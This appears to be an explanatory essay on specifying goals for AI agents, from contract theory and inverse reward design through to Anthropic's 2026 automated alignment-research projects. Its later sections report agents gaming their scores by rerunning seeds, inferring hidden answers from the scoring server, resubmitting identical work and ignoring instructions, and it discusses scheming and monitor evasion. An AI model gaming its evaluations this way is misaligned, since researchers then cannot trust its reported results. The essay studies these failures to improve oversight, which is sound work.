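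The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have *open texture*, meaning that a case nobody has thought of could always arise. He imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Existing usage doesn't determine whether it is gold, and however many tests we add to the definition, another such case could turn up. Vague words like "bald" are different, because people already disagree about familiar heads and a rule about the number of hairs would settle the matter.

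The company might define a late payment as one that arrives after midnight. That works until the bank introduces a service in which the money arrives at 11:59 and the confirmation at 12:01. The drafters made no mistake, because when they wrote the definition nobody had yet had to decide whether such a payment was late.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a deeper problem in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, but the pupil sincerely believes that this continues the series in the same way. The teacher could add a rule for interpreting "add 2", but the pupil could misread that rule too. This is the problem of underdetermination again, applied to instructions instead of evidence.

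On the usual reading of Wittgenstein, people follow a rule like "add 2" without trouble because they share training and customs, not because they hold a final interpretation that needs no further explanation. If that is right, a written goal works only to the extent that the agent applies it as its author would. Language models usually do, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. It is less certain that they will in unusual cases, where nobody has yet seen how the agent applies the goal.

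### What fills the gaps in a contract

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each party owes in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why real contracts fall short of this. People can't foresee every situation, and writing out the ones they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. Courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more.

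Even a contract that looks complete is usually incomplete. For example, a buyer might promise a farmer $200 for a hundred pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. Both probably assume that the buyer won't have to pay for rotten peas and that the farmer won't have to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, but the contract includes neither exception.

A precise target for one goal can also harm others that are harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than rewarding them for test scores, because the reward draws effort away from skills that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. An exact target for speed may likewise draw an agent's effort away from keeping the company's program readable, even if the goal statement mentions both.

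Contracts work anyway, because much of what they require comes from outside the text. Suppose a company pays someone for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it. A court would probably make a careless worker pay for the breakage, other employers might hear of it, and most people would feel ashamed. Both sides can count on these *implied terms* when they sign. A robot whose reward covers only boxes has no such terms, so it knocks the vase over.

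Human workers can fill gaps in their instructions because they know the relevant norms, and they face consequences for ignoring them. A modern language model has most of this knowledge. Its training data covers vases, contracts and breakages, and it would predict fairly well how a court would view a broken vase. The consequences are harder to reproduce, because an agent has no wages to lose. In METR's tests, o3 used exploits even though it could recognise that they went against the user's intention.

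Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving the agent something like a conscience, a penalty it attaches to any action it expects people to judge wrongful. They don't recommend a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, few people would care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Their paper proposes a research programme without testing it, and it predates today's language models. But it identifies the unwritten norms that a goal statement depends on, and developers have since tried to write some of them down.

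### Rules or judgement

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and serves as a standing goal statement behind every user task. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The version of 29 October 2026 therefore groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops most of the earlier style rules.

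The document still contains many rules, organised in a *chain of command* that ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends this ranking against the alternative of simply training models to do good. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what benefits society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone.

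OpenAI's updated Model Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes this passage and welcomes the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when values really conflict. He also regrets that the principle of controlling side effects has moved to a level where users can override it.

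Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, rewritten in January 2026 and about 23,000 words long, relies more on character and judgement. It explains its reasons at length and keeps only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't cover every situation, and the company worries that a model could learn the wrong lesson from following a rule where it serves no purpose. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't benefit the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people.

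Lawyers call this a choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that a rule takes effort to write, while a standard takes effort every time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often.

Rules work best when the person writing them knows the danger and can name it. In Roth and colleagues' tests, an explicit ban reduced cheating far more than a vague warning did. They help least when nobody foresaw the problem, as with the step that merges late payments, which an agent with good judgement would keep without being told to.

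An agent that uses judgement typically goes wrong by departing from an instruction to serve what it thinks is the purpose. If the old program rounds refunds wrongly, an agent following the rule "write the same tables" preserves the error. An agent that considers what the company really wants may correct it, and the accounts then no longer agree with those the auditors signed. The agent doesn't have the facts to know whether the correction helps. The best response is probably to preserve the error and report it, which both documents would support. Neither approach guarantees that a model behaves as the document describes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

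### Searching the documents for conflicts

Written values can contradict one another, just as rules can. A chain of command settles conflicts between levels by ranking them, but rules on the same level can also conflict. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists such conflicts among the problems with an earlier version of the spec.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts systematically. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that could only be satisfied by favouring one value over the other. In one request, someone about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

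Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

Disagreement between models from different companies doesn't by itself show a fault in a document, since the companies want different things. So the researchers took five OpenAI models, which were all supposed to follow the same Spec, and had three AI judges compare their answers with it. The judges found problems with all five answers in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of the requests, and in 5.1 per cent of the requests where the five models disagreed strongly. If very different answers all violate the Spec, there may be no answer that would satisfy it.

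Reading the cases confirmed that some of the conflicts were real. The Spec told models to assume the best about users' intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. Models could not follow both principles when a request might come from either a researcher or someone with bad intentions. In other cases, the Spec gave too little detail. All five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested legal means of self-defence, and the judges rated all the answers as equally compliant.

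The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. One user wanted a home-schooling science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the course plan because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. A grader applying a document like this will have the same difficulty, and turning each principle into a rubric would only lead to disagreement about how to word the rubric's items.

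These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to provoke conflicts. The five models had similar training, so they could also share a fault that the document didn't cause. The study covered only OpenAI's Spec, in a version from before the 2026 reorganisation, because no other detailed one was public then. It therefore gives no evidence on whether a document built on character would do better or worse.

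### Treating the goal as evidence

So far, the agent has had to work out what an instruction means and then carry it out. It can instead treat the words as evidence of what their author wanted. Listeners do this all the time. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to rewards. The designer writes a proxy reward while thinking about a particular training environment. The agent assumes that the proxy probably leads to good behaviour in that environment, and assumes nothing about how good it is elsewhere. In symbols,

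P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

V is the average true value of what an agent following the proxy would do in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. At β = 0 the designer picks at random, and at large β the designer almost always picks the best one. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the proxy it received which rewards the designer may have had in mind.

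Suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses one point for each square it crosses. On the training map, it can cross six squares of dirt or four squares of grass. The designer can add a penalty for grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or leave it out, which sends the robot over the grass.

If the designer minds grass, and each grass square lowers the true reward by an extra 1, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8. With β = 1, such a designer includes the penalty with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 88 per cent. If the designer doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability of including the penalty is about 12 per cent. If a robot starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely and then finds a penalty for grass in its reward, it should be 88 per cent sure that the designer minds grass.

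The robot is now moved to a new map, where the short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the long route crosses eight squares of dirt. The reward has no term for lava, so taken literally it favours the short route, with a total penalty of 4 instead of 8. But the training map had no lava, so the designer would have written the same reward whether the true extra penalty for lava was 0 or 10. The reward is therefore no evidence either way, and if the robot considered the two equally likely before, it still does.

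A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route, which has a penalty of 8, because the short route could have a penalty of 14. A robot that averages over the possibilities also takes the long route here, since the short route's average penalty is 9. But if it initially assigns only a 30 per cent probability to lava being harmful, the short route's average penalty falls to 7 and the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a version of worst-case planning.

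The company's ten test nights correspond to the training map, and late payments correspond to the lava. A new program can match the old tables on all ten nights with or without the merging step, so the company would have written the same criterion whether or not late payments matter. An agent that reasons this way concludes that the criterion is no evidence either way on whether the step is useful, and a cautious agent leaves the step in.

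In simulated grid worlds, an agent using the method entered lava far less often than one that took its reward literally, even when the designer had forgotten that lava exists and the agent had only raw sensor readings. The method worked less well when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because some lava then looked like the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge their method's drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The company's agent might likewise avoid every new method of speeding up the program. The calculation requires solving a planning problem many times, which is feasible in a grid but not in an office. The true reward must also be among the possibilities the agent considers, because evidence can't raise the probability of something the agent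 has ruled out.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* keeps the person involved throughout, unlike inverse reward design, in which the person writes a reward once. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced it in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The person and the agent both act and share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent does well by learning about the reward from what the person does, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

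Suppose the agent has a change ready for the nightly program. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the change is worth +10 to the company and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent asks a manager who always knows the right answer, the company gets +10 if the change is good and 0 if it is bad, which averages 6. As long as the agent is unsure and the manager is reliable, asking can't be worse than deciding alone, apart from the time it takes the manager to answer.

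If the manager gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

0.6(1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This is better than going ahead only if ε is below 0.4. Similarly, the agent loses its incentive to ask once it is certain what the company wants, even if it is wrong.

### The need for a theory of mistakes

Both methods depend on an assumption about how people err. Critics argue that nobody has a correct one and that data alone can't supply it. If a manager approves every change on Friday afternoons without comment, those changes may be unusually good, or the manager may be tired. The same approvals fit a careful manager with one set of preferences and a careless manager with another. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and that preferring the simplest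 explanation doesn't solve the problem.

An agent that wrongly assumes people's omissions are independent can become too confident that what they left out doesn't matter. Suppose three managers each write a goal for the program, and none mentions that it must resume after a power cut. The agent starts with a 50 per cent chance that this matters, and believes that a manager who cares about it forgets to mention it 30 per cent of the time. If the managers forget independently, all three do so only 2.7 per cent of the time, and the agent should conclude that there is less than a 3 per cent chance that resuming matters. But if all three filled in the same template, which had no space for it, their silence is no stronger evidence than one manager's, and the chance is about 23 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple and leaves out such systematic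 errors.

People may also leave out what matters most, because it seems too obvious to mention. A customer who hires a removal firm doesn't mention the colour of the van because it doesn't matter, but doesn't say "don't burn the furniture" because that is obvious. The formula for inverse reward design can't distinguish these two kinds of omission without good prior beliefs.

This objection shows that inference can't replace knowledge of the people involved. It is a weaker argument for taking goals literally, because a literal reading also makes an assumption about people, which is that they don't make mistakes. Language models learn a rough model of human mistakes in training, and it probably covers furniture and vans better than any formula from 2017. It may not cover the habits of one finance department, and the simplest way for an agent to learn those is to ask.

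### When agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much asking questions helps agents. A language model shortened the description of each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out important details. Agents attempted the problems with the full description, with the short one, and with the short one plus a simulated user who had the full description and could answer questions.

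Asking raised the share of problems solved by up to 74 per cent compared with working from the short version alone. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full description, while Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent. But the prompt in this test required the models to ask, and without such a prompt they almost never did.

A second test made questions optional and mixed full and short descriptions. Told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44 per cent of the short descriptions and asked needless questions on 8 per cent of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, these figures fell to 18 and 3 per cent. The same prompt led Claude Sonnet 3.5 to ask questions on 36 per cent of the full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt.

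Needless questions add up quickly if most tasks are clear. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 tasks are unclear. Claude Sonnet 3.5, at its tested rates with the strongest prompt, would ask questions on roughly 18 of those and 29 of the 80 clear ones, so more than half of its interruptions would be needless. The models tested are now old, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns. But there is still a trade-off between catching unclear tasks and interrupting clear ones, and the same prompt can have opposite effects on different models.

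*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models and a situation closer to the company's. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on the freelancing website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then builds the software with no further contact, much like an agent that works overnight.

| | No contact with the client | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
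|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures show the share of tasks on which the software passed every test. Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between agents' scores with almost no information and their scores with all of it. The low scores in the first column exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the tests required details an agent could hardly guess, such as how to start the program. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed 67 per cent of tasks after asking. Agents had instructions to ask, so the study doesn't show whether they would ask unprompted.

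An agent can misunderstand the answers it gets. The researchers copied each agent after its conversation with the client and quizzed the copy about the requirements, so that the quiz couldn't give hints to the agent building the software. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. An agent's software met a requirement 86 to 91 per cent of the time when the agent had answered correctly about it, but only 34 to 68 per cent of the time when it had answered wrongly. The company could use a simple version of this check by having the agent explain the task in its own words before the staff go home.

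### What a question costs

Whether an agent should ask a question depends partly on how soon someone can answer it. If a wrong guess would waste five hours and a question takes ten minutes of a manager's time, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of guessing wrong is more than one in thirty. But if the question comes up at one in the morning and nobody will answer until eight, an agent that stops to wait loses seven hours to avoid a possible loss of five. It would do better to choose the more likely interpretation, write down the assumption and carry on, if someone can undo the result. If a wrong guess would delete the only copy of an archive, the agent should wait for an answer or work on something else in the meantime.

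*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, similarly classifies their responses to unclear requests. An assistant can ask, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of noticing the problem. Showing no sign is the worst for users because they have no warning that part of the answer rests on a guess.

Asking early avoids much of the waiting. Li and colleagues found that when real clients revealed requirements missing from their first request, on average 69 per cent came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, perhaps because clients thought of them only once they saw some of the work, in which case no opening interview would catch them.

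Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 unclear programming tasks, found that excess questions can take up the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the answers add irrelevant material to the agent's instructions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they learned nearly the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. The least useful questions were about details of the code that the user was unlikely to know.

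An agent's questions might also show whether it shares the company's aims. An agent with different aims has more to lose from being corrected, so a willingness to ask for correction could be a good sign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose this idea but note that an agent could exploit it by asking only about matters where it already agrees with people. Counting questions is therefore not enough, because an agent could ask twenty about file names and never mention that it has stopped writing to the archive.

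## A worked case: setting research goals for AI agents

An agent can ask about the nightly program and get an answer, because someone at the company knows what the program is for. In research, even the person who sets the goal may not know what a good result would look like. The criterion then has to make it possible to recognize good work that nobody could have described beforehand.

In 2026 Anthropic published two projects that tried this with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. People designed a score, and agents proposed methods, ran the experiments and tried to raise the score.

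### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*. A weak AI model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a measure of how well the stronger model does despite its teacher's mistakes, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which in plain words is

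PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

"Teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher accuracy is 60 per cent, the student accuracy is 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.5. In the 2023 experiments, the largest strong models often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks, but only about a tenth when trained to judge chat responses.

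In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents. The student had to learn which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, those scores correspond to accuracies of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from.

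Several choices made the score usable. Wen and colleagues picked two models far apart in ability, because PGR divides by the gap between them. A chance difference of one point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is two points. Both models were small enough to train in under two hours, so the agents could test many ideas. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which received the agents' predictions and returned only a score.

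Each agent got a different, deliberately vague research direction. A comparison team without directions soon converged on a few ideas and ended with a lower score. In preliminary tests, the agents also did worse when given a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas.

### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not foreseen. Some exploited patterns in the data. In one set of maths problems, the most common answer was often correct, so an agent could label the examples without the weak teacher. Others trained the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, which control the random parts of training, and kept the run that happened to score highest. The server scored unlimited submissions, so agents could also infer some of the correct answers from changes in the score. When the researchers fixed one problem, the agents found another.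 Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The regularities in the data support the claim that specifying goals depends mostly on evidence and measurement. The server calculated the score correctly from data the agents were free to use, but PGR measures only the student's accuracy, not whether it learned anything from its teacher. The leaked answers count against the claim, because a server that revealed less would have prevented the leak.

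Wen and colleagues ran the main experiment on chat responses because that dataset was the hardest to exploit. Even so, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, since the agents used the test scores to choose among their methods. A better test is whether a method works on new data. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where most human-tuned methods scored about 0.2. Another of their methods worked on maths but failed on code.

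New data doesn't expose every shortcut, though. On maths and code, methods that exploited regularities also did well on test questions that were harder or came from a different source, because the same regularities held there.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method gained half a point, which could easily be chance. It had a PGR of 0.78, while the best method had reached 0.97, so the result doesn't show that the best method would fail. Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they came from.

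They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Agents can propose and test ideas if people supply a score that the agents can raise without overfitting.

### Ten failures and a stricter score

Anthropic's next project had a more elaborate criterion. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents working on ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. Five agents worked on each fault for up to about two days. Every method they proposed was a program that trained the faulty model for roughly half an hour.

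Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The share of the gap that a method closes on one benchmark is

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. This has the same form as PGR. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares. Suppose a method has these results:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
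|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The product of the shares is 0.12, and its cube root is about 0.49. A rival method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on A, all of it on C and none on B has a higher ordinary average, 0.63 against 0.55, but its geometric mean is 0. The score also rises most when the gain is on the weakest benchmark. For the original method, closing another tenth of the gap on B raises the score to 0.55, while closing another tenth on C raises it only to 0.51.

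A model can become safer by becoming useless, so Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if, on any of these tests, the trained model's error range lay entirely below the original model's.

Another benchmark was hidden from the agents, who never learned its name and whose operating system prevented them from reading its data. It measured the same fault in a different setting, so a method that had only adapted to the visible benchmarks should have done badly on it.

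Before training a model, the agent had to describe its method and reasoning in a short paper, which it couldn't change once the results were in. This prevented it from inventing an explanation to fit the score. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and looked for forbidden data.

The last test was an audit, in which an AI model invented new situations to provoke the fault and then judged the responses. The audit was an independent test of the chosen method because nobody had used it to choose anything, whereas Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

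### What the agents achieved

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The audited methods reduced the faults in almost every version of the audit and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The capability check was looser than it sounds because, with a few hundred questions per test, it reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain a drop in all ten. In the web version of their paper, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserved general ability, which is more accurate than the original wording. Another version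 has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

A monitor later found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to evade the monitor.

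For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and did so for every fault. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

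Starting the agents from human ideas made no measurable difference. Giving five agents five different ideas didn't either, because they converged on similar methods anyway. This seems to conflict with the April result, where different directions helped a great deal. But the tasks and agents had changed, and the April comparison was between just two teams, so it is hard to say which result would hold elsewhere.

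### Why one benchmark wasn't enough

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for *prompt injection*, a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that had been part of the usual score, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9 per cent).

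The same method closed 69.4 per cent of the gap on the hidden benchmark. Anyone who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the method worked generally. A single held-out test can therefore miss the problem.

Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other tests was close to zero. Relying on a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing more requests, including harmless ones. A separate check rejected methods for this reason, and on two of the three benchmarks the rejected methods closed far more of the gap than the accepted ones.

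The same trade-off appeared when agents tried to fix ten faults at once in larger models. A single fault that didn't improve would have reduced the plain geometric mean to 0, so Chen and colleagues multiplied the geometric mean over the faults that improved by the share that improved. If eight of the ten faults improve and their geometric mean is 0.30, the score is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24.

They also added checks for other ways a model can look safe, such as producing nonsense or behaving well only when it recognises the audit. On one of the larger models, the highest-scoring method closed 48 per cent of the gap by this measure, but it failed the check for needless refusals. The best method that passed every check closed 22 per cent.

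In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But here the agent optimised the audit score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

More optimisation didn't always help on the independent audit either. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method gained 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of these faults, so the gains may have slowed rather than stopped. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found a clearer case in climate and energy-grid prediction. On one task, an extra 60 hours of work by a coding agent lowered its performance on held-out data.

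### When the score looks fine

Other research runs in mid-2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether agents are doing what their researchers want. In each, a team of about five Claude agents submitted a couple of hundred results, usually over 16 hours, and a leaderboard ranked them by their score on hidden data.

One team of agents had to teach a model groups of related concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. Researchers later copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked the copies what they were trying to do. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public test was uninformative and was working directly on the hidden score. A third had submitted more than ten nearly identical methods to benefit from random variation. None of this was visible in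 the rising score, though the run still produced useful results.

Another team of agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The team's score reached the maximum almost immediately, so the agents built harder tests and used them to find a better method. The researchers considered this their most successful run by far, and a repeat went much the same way. They suspect that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because their score could not go any higher. However, this is only one task, and the agents' descriptions of their work became so obscure that people struggled to check it.

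Results were worse on a fuzzy task, in which agents had to gather evidence for a blog post and an AI judge scored each draft. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied and kept resubmitting the same text. When the researchers told them to do proper research, they mostly continued to follow the original instruction to maximise the score. One agent started collecting new data after a restart cleared its memory of the contest, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

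The researchers found many of these problems by asking the agents, which could have lied. The questions may also have changed the answers by showing what the researchers cared about. An agent's submissions are better evidence of what it is pursuing, though reading hundreds of them takes time.

### Can better evaluations remove the bottleneck?

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that even if designing evaluations is the bottleneck, designing more of them won't be enough for the most important questions in alignment. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to show that the next one is safe. Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, the resulting safety assessment could be convincing but wrong.

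One reason is that the errors left after review tend to be the ones reviewers are bad at catching. Suppose agents make ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious ones but only one of the subtle ones. Nine of the ten remaining errors are subtle. If developers also train the next agents on the reviewers' verdicts, those agents will make fewer obvious errors but about as many subtle ones. The reviewers will find less to correct and may conclude that the research has become reliable.

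Evidence from similar agents also isn't independent. Suppose people think there is an even chance that the next model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 against scheming, a risk of about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the risk at 33 per cent. In the August project, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, carried out the audits and judged the results, so they may well have shared some errors.

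The third difficulty is that researchers can't directly measure some of the properties that matter. They can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. In most sciences, later experiments would correct a bad judgement, but here researchers might discover the mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system.

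Chen and colleagues reply that their own project is relatively safe because it uses a benchmark, not a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a method works. That is a fair answer about the score, but people still chose the benchmarks, after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 responses from each, and decided how much loss of ability to tolerate. The two papers are also closer than they may seem, because Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure and warn that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is rare or unknown.

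Researchers still disagree about how far success on measurable faults will help with faults that can't be measured. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents for work that nobody can score. But checking whether the solution had succeeded would require someone to evaluate that work, which is the original problem.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but don't estimate how often these errors occur. Wen and colleagues report that people can so far understand the agents' methods, and that checking them takes far less time than inventing them. This is encouraging, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with errors that such a check would miss. One of their proposals would help measure these errors by having agents continue research projects that people have already finished, but whose results are too recent to appear in the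 agents' training data. The researchers would then know the right answer.

### Should alignment research have a score?

Researchers were already debating the value of such scores before these projects. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argued that alignment research suffers because people can't tell whether it is making progress. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few prominent researchers have too much influence over what counts as important.

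Marks proposed a way to measure progress in alignment auditing, the part of the field that looks for hidden faults in AI models. Researchers would plant faults in test models and count how often an auditing agent finds them. A new tool would count as progress if it raised that rate. For example, if an agent finds the fault in 40 of 100 audits without a tool and in 55 with it, the tool has raised the rate by 15 percentage points. Anyone with the same test models can repeat the comparison.

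Richard Ngo objected that great scientific advances often introduce new concepts, which nobody can score in terms of the old ones. Physicists after Galileo, for example, could not have known which number to improve to reach later discoveries. Ngo also thinks bad metrics are worse than none, because they lead people astray. Marks agreed about bad metrics but was defending a particular one, and argued that solving a problem nobody else can is a good way to show that an insight is real.

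The run with the useless score gives Ngo's view some support, since the agents did their best work once the official number had stopped mattering. But they still used metrics, harder ones they made themselves and could change as they learned more about the problem. This suggests treating scores as provisional, which fits Marks's own expectation that the tests would have to change as AI systems do.

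Others doubted the details of Marks's proposal. Fabien Roger expected most tools to find a given fault either almost always or almost never, so building good test models would matter more than measuring small improvements. Ryan Greenblatt worried mainly that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous systems they stood for. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so simply observing their behaviour works better on them than it might on a more capable system.

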